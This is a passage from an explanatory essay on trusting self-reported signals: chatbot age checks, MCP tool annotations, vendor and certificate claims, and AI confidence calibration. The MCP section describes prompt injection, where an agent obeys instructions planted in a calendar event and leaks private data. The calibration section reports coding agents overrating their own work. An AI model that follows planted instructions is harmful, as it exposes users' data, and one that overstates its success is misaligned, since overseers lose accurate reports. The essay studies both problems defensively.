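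The methods affect privacy differently. A document check reveals a great deal once, to a company that the user has to trust. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an age estimate with OpenAI. Age prediction requires no action from the user, but OpenAI keeps analysing when they use the service and what they talk about. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, so a user can end the analysis by showing Persona their face or an identity document.

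Some designs are less intrusive because they check fewer people. Five of the social media services in Ofcom's sample let everyone in and asked for proof of age only when someone tried to open adult material. In each month from July to November 2025, between 2% and 5% of their active UK users completed a check.

The most visible errors in age prediction are adults misclassified as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports adults stuck in teen mode and suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions on topics that interest teenagers may be the cause. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's similar system had wrongly flagged "countless" adults. Neither article gives an error rate, and complaints alone are not enough to calculate one.

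Even a fairly good system would produce many such complaints. The imaginary age gate described earlier admitted 98,000 self-declared adults, of whom 3,000 were minors. Suppose its operator adds a prediction system that correctly flags 70% of those minors and wrongly flags 3% of the 95,000 real adults (these rates are also invented). The system catches 2,100 minors and flags 2,850 adults. The gate now misses 18% of all minors, down from 60%, but about 58% of the people it flags are adults. Among ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, a similar error rate would affect tens of millions of people.

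The harm of mistaking an adult for a minor depends on what the adult loses. Adults whom OpenAI wrongly flags lose access to some material, such as romantic or violent role play, until they verify their age. Because this does limited harm, OpenAI can reasonably flag people on weaker evidence than it would need to close their accounts.

Exclusion affects fewer people but is harder to fix. An adult who has no identity document and looks young may be unable to leave the teen version. OpenAI says that adults moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, but it warns that verification is not available to every account. Ofcom asks services to make their checks work for all users, and the services it examined offered three methods on average.

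Cost is a weak objection to age checks, at least for large services. Ofcom put the median cost at about six pence per check among the companies it studied, though it found signs that smaller companies may struggle. Pornography sites have lost more from falling traffic and advertising revenue than from paying for the checks.

That lost traffic raises the more serious objection that children may simply go elsewhere. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 in two rounds, before and after British pornography sites introduced checks. Five children visited such sites in both rounds, and their visits to Pornhub, which had introduced checks, fell from 122 to 8. But one fourteen-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the first round visited 25 different pornography services in the second. Five children are a very small sample, but in wider traffic estimates, visits to sites with checks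 also fell sharply, while 10 of the 17 unchecked sites that Ofcom analysed gained visitors. A teenager who dislikes ChatGPT's restrictions could switch to a chatbot without an age gate, though Ofcom's evidence does not cover that.

Stronger checks also wrongly pass some people, and these errors are easy to overlook. Four dating services that used facial age estimation told Ofcom that they had later identified fewer than 0.04% of the users they checked as under 18. Yet 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds in the UK visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps in December 2025, the same share as before the checks. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours, depending on the app. The 12% figure comes from a panel with only 118 teenagers of that age, so it represents about 14 people, some of whom may never have passed the check. The low rate of later detections could mean either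 that the check worked or that the services rarely noticed the children who had passed it.

Ofcom recommends fixes for this. One is a challenge age, which requires further proof from anyone who doesn't look comfortably older than 18. Another is liveness detection, which makes it harder for a child to pass by holding up a photograph of an adult. The dating services began adding both after Ofcom contacted them.

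These objections are all reasons for a service to check fewer people, offer several methods and keep the consequences of a mistake small, but they do not make a declared age more accurate.

### Tools that describe themselves

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that can search a mailbox, delete a file or book a room. Other people usually write these tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to them. In MCP, a server offers the tools, and a client, the application in which the agent runs, decides whether the agent may use a tool without asking the user.

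To make that decision the client has to know what a tool does, and the easiest source is the server. Since March 2025 the protocol has let servers attach annotations to each tool. The maintainers explain them in a post of March 2026 on the Model Context Protocol blog. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each is a yes-or-no hint:

| Hint | Question | Answer if the server gives none | How a client might use it |
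|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| Destructive | Could its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside entities, such as websites? | Yes | Examine what comes back for untrusted content |

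If a server sends no annotations, the client should use the most cautious defaults and assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The maintainers kept annotations optional to keep servers easy to write. As a result, many servers send none, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Cautious defaults cover missing annotations but can't protect against false ones. A server can mark its tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

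Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised a problem with that rule while the proposal was under review. The information would be very useful if it were trustworthy, Spahr-Summers wrote, but it was unclear what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The final specification is a compromise. Every annotation is a hint, clients are supposed to distrust hints by default, and each client decides how much weight to give a hint based on the information it has about the server.

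The defaults support Hosmer's position. Each is already the worst case, so an annotation can only repeat it or relax it. Repeating it doesn't change the level of caution, and relaxing it on the basis of an untrusted annotation is the mistake that MITRE catalogues as CWE-807. A client that applies the defaults strictly therefore loses no safety by ignoring untrusted hints.

The compromise makes more sense given how people use clients in practice. If a client treated every unlabelled tool as destructive, it would show so many warnings that users would probably stop reading them. An explicit "destructive" label helps the client single out the calls that most need attention. A server's developer has little reason to apply that label falsely, so the client can give it some weight even when it comes from an unknown server.

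Under the compromise, the client must decide which servers to trust. The maintainers report that most clients treat installation as the trust signal and make no further distinction. This replaces the hard question of whether a server describes its tools truthfully with the easy one of whether the user added it. Users install a server because they want what it offers, and few will have compared its labels with its code. They may not know who runs it, whereas the administrators who listed trusted machines for rlogin knew who ran those machines. A server that someone else runs can also change after installation.

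The maintainers do not mention a deadline as a cause. They describe finer degrees of trust as an opportunity that few products have taken up. For example, a company that runs its own servers behind a login could base policy on those servers' annotations and treat a random server's annotations as information at best.

### Hints and contracts

Even accurate annotations can mislead, because a tool's danger depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent's combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and ability to send information out, which together make data theft possible. Language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and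 a tool that runs code.

A tool that searches email, for example, is correctly labeled read-only because it changes nothing. It may be harmless in a session with no route to the outside. But if the agent also reads strangers' web pages and can send messages, the tool supplies private data that an attacker could steal. A client that skips confirmation because the tool is read-only overlooks this risk, since the label only covers whether the tool modifies anything.

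Five proposals for annotations to fill such gaps were open in March 2026. Two had reached the draft stage. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps in production, and the other was a broader set for governance and user experience. The remaining three, still at the proposal stage, would add hints named for unsafe output, secrets and trust. An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic was forming to consider the five together. Its agenda included whether a tool's responses should also carry annotations, and whether clients should evaluate some annotations while a tool is running instead of relying on a declaration made beforehand.

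The maintainers suggest several questions to ask of any new annotation, including what a client would do differently because of it and whether it is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision but may be false, while the system enforces a contract, so a decision can depend on it. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its author needs a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the network or the environment where the tool runs.

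A closed-world label from a tool's author does not guarantee that the tool cannot send customer records out of a company. A firewall rule that blocks the tool's outgoing connections comes much closer, because it works the same way whatever the author has declared. The rule also blocks legitimate connections, and someone has to maintain it. Developers of autonomous agents tend to accept these drawbacks. They regard confirmation prompts as interruptions and rely on sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. Corporate users, by contrast, often ask for more annotations than MCP has.

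Both groups could make more use of existing labels. According to the Model Context Protocol post, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent in wide use was a read-only mode in GitHub's product, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

### When a self-reported label is enough

A declared age and a stranger's read-only flag both fail the independence test for an authoritative signal, because the party being checked sets them. They differ on the other tests. An honest date of birth gives a person's exact age and never goes out of date, although a child may borrow a parent's account. But age is only a rough guide to vulnerability, since an adult in a crisis may need more protection than a calm seventeen-year-old. An honest read-only flag is a worse guide to harm, as the email example shows, and it may become false when the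 server's owner changes the code.

Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends on what the label is used for, which is also what a builder can most easily change. A chatbot can accept a declared age when choosing the reading level of an explanation, but ask for better evidence before allowing sexual role play. A client can use an untrusted server's title to name a tool on a menu, where the worst result is usually a misleading name, but still ask the user before running the tool.

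As with the evil bit, a gate can act without further proof on a label that adds restrictions on its author, but a label that relaxes them needs support from something the author does not control. For a tool, the company may have written the server itself, or there may be limits that hold even if the label is false. For example, if an agent works on copies of a user's files in a sandbox without a network connection, the client can accept a server's label that a tool is read-only, because if the label is false, the user will need little more than a fresh copy of the files.

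## Vendor claims, certificates and metadata

A company that buys an AI product also gets the vendor's description of it, or vendor metadata, which may include accuracy figures, certificates, licences and statements about the supplier's configuration. Most vendors have something to lose from making false claims, and many of their claims are true. But a claim that is true of the cases the vendor tested may not hold for the buyer's cases.

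Buyers accept such claims partly because a proper test takes data, staff and time, while the vendor's figure is available at the sales call. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly install sepsis warning tools without testing them on their own patients. Relying on a certificate also seems to shift responsibility to the supplier, since a manager can produce it if something goes wrong, but the harm still falls on the buyer's own patients or users.

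### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

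Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

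In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's area under the curve was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 of all stays (18%).

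The model caught 843 sepsis cases, or 33%, and about one alert in eight was correct. It flagged 18% of patients, and choosing the same share at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much. It also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

A hospital could not have predicted the misses or the alerts from Epic's figure, because both depend on the threshold, and the number of false alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. But the area under the curve was also well below Epic's range. Epic had defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse the company of getting its analysis wrong. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals vary in how they bill, and dated the onset from when a clinician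 acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Clinicians' behaviour had become a proxy for the disease. A model that learns from such data can score well by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but this does not help warn the doctor. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers later used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

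Accuracy also depended on the patients. In a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

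Epic released a second version in November 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, and its developers replaced the old outcome labels with a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the vendor's claim. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, close to the poor Michigan result at one site and equal to the best figure Epic had claimed for it at another.

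The better model still needs local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these settings did not have sepsis. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the results do not cover hospitals that use it untuned.

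Even the favourable headline figure depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. A model can do well on the first measure by giving a high score at some point in a long stay, but a nurse has to decide whether to act on the current alert.

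By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan findings. None of these studies mentions a deadline. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, which may have made an off-the-shelf tool attractive, but any role for haste is an inference.

### An AI detector with a 98% claim

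Epic had at least tested its model on hospital patients. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no reliable evidence for that figure. The tool's model was suited only to academic writing, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), but customers submitted marketing text. It was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

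According to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not built or trained the model, and had not tested whether its accuracy carried over to the kind of text Workado's users typically submit. A customer who trusted the 98% figure without testing it was therefore relying on a company that had not tested the model for that use either.

The true figure is the share of AI-written texts that the tool recognised, so about 47% passed as human. Truth in Advertising describes it as a hair better than a coin toss, which isn't quite right because the figure doesn't cover how often the tool labelled human writing as AI-written. The FTC's analysis does not give that rate, which an editor who rejects flagged articles would need most.

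The FTC approved its final order 3–0 on 28 August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect that evidence will have to cover how a model was trained and tested, but they note in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard is still developing. The order came nearly two years after some of the disputed claims appeared on Workado's website. It binds only Workado, but a buyer can ask for the same evidence before paying. The FTC's account does not mention time pressure.

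### Licence labels on datasets

A developer who wants to train a commercial model on a public dataset has to know whether the dataset's creator allows commercial use. The quickest way to check is to read the licence label on the site that hosts the data. If the label is wrong, the developer can end up violating the creator's terms or being sued. The mistake is hard to undo, because removing the data from a finished model may require retraining the model.

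In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. They searched for any licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data itself, then compared it with the labels on three popular sites. The sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The search reduced the share without a licence to 30%, so most of the missing licences could be found. The labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, if a blank label on a restricted dataset counts as permissive.

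Developers who look for data they can use commercially will mostly ignore blank labels and pick the datasets marked as available. The audit's counts also show how often that label was right:

| Site | Labelled for commercial use | Audit agreed | Audit found no licence | Audit found a ban on commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 (22%) | 58 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 (35%) | 122 (26%) |
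| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 (9%) | 7 (2%) |

The audit confirmed fewer than two in five of the Hugging Face licence labels that allowed commercial use. Carelessness seems to have been the usual cause, as contributors often copied the licence for a repository's code and applied it to the data. Mahari and colleagues do not say whether the contributors were in a hurry.

Some of the bans are open to dispute. The audit treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from its output, as a ban on commercial use, although the terms may not bind someone who only downloads that output. The audit may also have missed some restrictions, because it recorded what creators declared, and a creator who assembled a dataset from other people's web pages may not have had the right to license it. The counts date from 2023, and the sites may have corrected many labels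 since.

### Compliance certificates

A security certificate looks like stronger evidence because an outsider signs it. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls, such as limits on who can access which systems. A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Large companies and governments often ask suppliers for such documents, and having them can decide who wins a contract, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

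Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through certification in days instead of weeks or months. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of undermining the audits. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing.

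Delve denied this. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that customers are responsible for finalising their own documents. Each party can rely on someone else. The auditor works from evidence that customers collected on Delve's platform, the customers start from templates, and the companies that read the report may not have spoken to any of them.

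Its chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded part of the criticism in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "moved quickly to scale and as we did, fell short" of its standard. Delve was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards, had halted automation that touched audits, and offered customers free re-audits. Kaushik also accused the anonymous writer of using stolen data and fabricated claims. The central allegation is unproven. Delve itself links its shortcomings to rapid growth but does not mention a deadline for any particular audit, so the evidence on the role of speed is limited.

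A company can be secure even if its audit is doubtful. Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve, and that the doubt was about the verification. Scape's own customers can't see those controls, so they know less about its security than they thought.

Even a sound certificate may be weak evidence that a product is secure, as the case of another Delve customer, LiteLLM, shows. LiteLLM makes open-source software that lets programs use more than a hundred AI models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, according to TechInformed, and DigitalToday, citing TechCrunch, reports that it had obtained two certifications through Delve. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security townhall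 updates*, the versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

LiteLLM believed that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its own build system. That account does not implicate Delve, and a careful auditor might also have missed a compromised scanner. LiteLLM still left Delve for a competitor, Vanta, and looked for its own auditors. It also hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine its product directly. By April it had fixed several flaws in the software, at least one of them critical, according to *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026).

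LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that the company then completed its recertification, which an independent auditor validated. On 21 October its release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the cause to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, which give access to a company's code. The signature on the package was genuine, but it only proved that the package came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

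Two attacks on one company aren't enough evidence to judge whether certified suppliers are safer than others on average. Certified suppliers may well be safer, since preparing for an audit forces a company to write down who has access to what. But an auditor reports on selected controls during a past period, so a customer deciding whether to install today's release can't use the report to find out what is in it.

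### What a buyer can reasonably accept

No hospital can retest all of the thousands of products it uses, and few employ people who could evaluate a prediction model. If every customer repeated every test, the work would cost more than most of the errors it prevented. Vendors' claims are also sometimes correct, as Epic's were about the second version of its model.

These are good reasons to check claims selectively, and one way to choose which to check is to ask whether the buyer would notice if the claim were false. If a vendor says that a transcription tool handles Portuguese and it doesn't, users will complain on the first day, so the buyer can take the vendor's word for it. When a sepsis model misses a patient, no alert appears, and if the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis. Claims about silent failures need evidence from someone other than the vendor, and usually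 a local check too.

A useful check can be much smaller than a published study. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day in 2019, so it would have collected 100 in two weeks. If it had run the model without showing staff the alerts and found that it caught 33 of the 100 cases, the true detection rate would very probably have been between 24% and 42%. Even this rough estimate would have been enough to stop a purchase. The hospital would still have had to work out which patients had sepsis, including those the model did not flag. A hospital a tenth the size would need about four months to collect 100 cases, and might do better to rely on results from similar hospitals. Any hospital can count alerts from the first day, without knowing who has sepsis.

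Other claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for accepting it | Local check |
|---|---|---|
| A model's accuracy | An independent test on similar cases, with the harm defined as the buyer defines it | Run the model silently on recent cases, then count misses and alerts |
| A dataset's licence | A licence from the creator that covers the data as well as the code | Follow the label to its source, and apply the strictest licence in a mixture |
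| A security certificate | The full report, from an auditor whom the buyer can identify and contact | Compare the period and systems it covers with what the buyer will use |
| A configuration, such as a test environment with no internet access | The current settings, from whoever controls them | Try to connect to an outside address |

The last of these checks takes minutes, so buyers rarely have a good excuse for skipping it. The first can take months, and some buyers will have to go ahead without it. They can still limit what depends on the claim, for instance by using a sepsis score to see a patient sooner but never to delay seeing one.

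Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its components, were protected in March. The image fixed the exact version of each component, so it did not pick up the malicious releases from PyPI, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. In October the attackers' version also reached LiteLLM's own container registries, and a customer who updated to it that day would have needed another defence, such as a firewall that stopped the stolen keys from leaving the customer's network.

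## Model confidence as permission to proceed

A vendor's accuracy figure describes how a product performs on average, but many AI systems also attach a number to each result, such as 97% for a photo label or 90% for a code change. An engineer can accept results that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person. This check takes one line of code and looks more careful than accepting everything. Whether it is more careful depends on what the number measures, and engineers call at least three different numbers "confidence".

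### Three numbers with one name

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It computes a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence. Softmax doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 97% of the time when its confidence is 0.97.

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can read off the probability that the next piece is "B". Longer answers are harder to interpret because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same fact. A low probability for one sentence may only mean that the fact could be worded in other ways.

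The third number is the confidence a language model states when someone asks how sure it is. Getting this number requires no access to the model's internals, so it is often the only kind of confidence available to customers of a commercial model. But the model generates "90%" as it generates any other text, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that the figure may partly reflect how the request is phrased. Like a model's written reasoning, it may not show what the model believes.

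### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for every *p* between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Researchers usually summarise departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

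ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

An expected calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. A badly wrong bin with few cases barely changes the average, so for high-risk uses some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to the gap between neural networks' confidence and their accuracy. On a set of small images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% because its confidence had risen more than its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen using labelled examples, reduced that ECE to 1.26%. Dividing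 by a number above 1 makes the confidence less extreme without changing which category scores highest.

Finding the number takes a fraction of a second, so a team under deadline can easily do it. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples came from the same distribution as the cases the model would later be used on. A team that calibrates on last year's benchmark has not met that condition when it deploys the model to current users.

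A gate also needs scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. If it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The area under the curve, which Epic reported for its sepsis model, measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, and 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

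### The price of a lower error rate

In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases it scores at or above a threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) describes this method by its coverage, the share of cases the system handles alone, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, lowers risk too. The caller defers the remaining cases after the model has answered. In abstention, the model itself picks "I don't know" from the available answers, a behaviour it has to learn in training.

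The choice of score can matter more than the choice of threshold. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares scores for Qwen-7B, a small language model, on school science questions. With a score based on the average probability of the answer's text, the gate could handle only 0.9% of the questions while keeping errors to 10%. With a score based on the model's check of its own answers, it could handle 46.3% at the same error rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-checking helped much less, and a total of the text probabilities did better. A team that had tested only on science questions would have picked the wrong score for TruthfulQA.

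### A calibrated gate that fails one group

Suppose a system screens 10,000 messages for danger. It sends 2,000 low-confidence cases to people and decides the other 8,000 itself, with a confidence of 98% on each. It makes 160 errors, which is 2%, exactly as calibration predicts. Now suppose that 200 of the 8,000 messages are in a dialect that was rare in the training data. (The numbers are invented.)

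| Messages the system decides | Cases | Confidence | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the rare dialect | 200 | 98% | 80 | 40% |
| All others | 7,800 | 98% | 80 | 1% |
| Total | 8,000 | 98% | 160 | 2% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) over the 8,000 cases is zero. At 98% confidence, the system should make 4 errors on the dialect messages and 156 on the rest. It makes 80 on each, which is 76 too many on the dialect messages and 76 too few on the rest, and these differences cancel in the ECE. Raising the threshold would not help, since the dialect messages get confidence scores as high as the rest.

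A random audit could easily miss this. A sample of 400 accepted messages would contain about 8 errors, as expected, and only about 10 dialect messages. If the team thought to sample 50 dialect messages, it would find about 20 errors. Sending all 200 dialect messages to people would increase reviewers' work by a tenth and, if they judged correctly, halve the system's errors.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports the same pattern in real classifiers. Deferring low-confidence cases usually improves average accuracy, so it can look successful even while the accuracy gap between groups widens. It can still work well if the model is equally accurate across groups before any deferral. A team can measure this first, provided it knows which groups to compare.

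The 2% also combines false passes and false blocks. Confidence estimates the probability that the model is right, but the expected-cost rule for a safety gate uses the probability of harm.

### Language models after post-training

Language models that have only learned to predict text tend to be reasonably calibrated. Post-training, which turns them into assistants, makes them less so. OpenAI found this with GPT-4, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a general pattern. One reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

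The kind of post-training affects a model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model. The original and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on people's preferences between answers. Even original models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering.

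*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the loss of calibration in six open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The average expected calibration error (ECE), based on the probability of each option, was 6% before post-training and 19% after it. It reached 22% in the usual chat format, although accuracy had risen by about five points.

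Stated confidence was much worse calibrated. The researchers asked each model for a percentage confidence in each of the four options in turn. The larger Qwen3 model, in its chat form, had an ECE of 68%. A model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 75%, because three of every four options are wrong. Qwen3 was therefore giving high percentages to most of the wrong options as well.

They also found that models gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. A gate that relies on asking the model "how sure are you?" after it answers in the same chat therefore uses the more inflated figure. Pasting the answer into a user's message reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

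Newer commercial models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with 25% stated confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't isolate calibration, but a model that scores worse than this baseline is overstating its confidence.

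Overconfidence is greatest on hard tasks, where engineers using a confidence gate most need a warning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 somewhat older models, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were often underconfident on easy tests. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of success but succeeded 9.6% of the time. A threshold tuned on easy cases will therefore be too lenient on hard ones.

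### Agents that judge their own work

An agent may take dozens of steps to reach an answer, and any of them can go wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each finished change without seeing the test results and estimated the probability that it worked.

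| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A gate that accepted every change with an estimated 70% or higher chance of being correct would have passed 72% of the failures. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the change was correct, reduced that share to 45% but roughly doubled the cost per task.

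For GPT-5.2 Codex, an ordinary statistical correction reduced the ECE more than the bug hunt did, from 0.42 to 0.01. But this rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so they still barely separated good changes from bad ones. Most scores would now be near 35%, and a gate with a high threshold would send almost every change to a person. That is the right outcome for a signal this weak, even if the team hoped to automate more of the review.

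These models have since been superseded, but a stronger one showed a similar gap on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because the conjectures were already solved or had faulty statements. The model put its chance of success on the other 87 at 61.7% on average, which implies about 54 solutions. It found 9, all with computer-checked proofs.

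The model's nine new theorems are a remarkable result. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so its estimates carried some information, and a mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with the highest-rated. But anyone who treated a rating of 75% or higher as permission to announce a solution would have been wrong about three times in four. The model's choice of problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, since anyone who picks tasks by estimated chance of success will pick many whose chances they have overestimated.

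### Face recognition and the 80% default

Face recognition systems also produce a score that is easy to mistake for a probability. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The resulting score describes how similar two photographs are, but the chance that they show the same person also depends on who is in the database. If the culprit isn't in it, every match is false, whatever its score.

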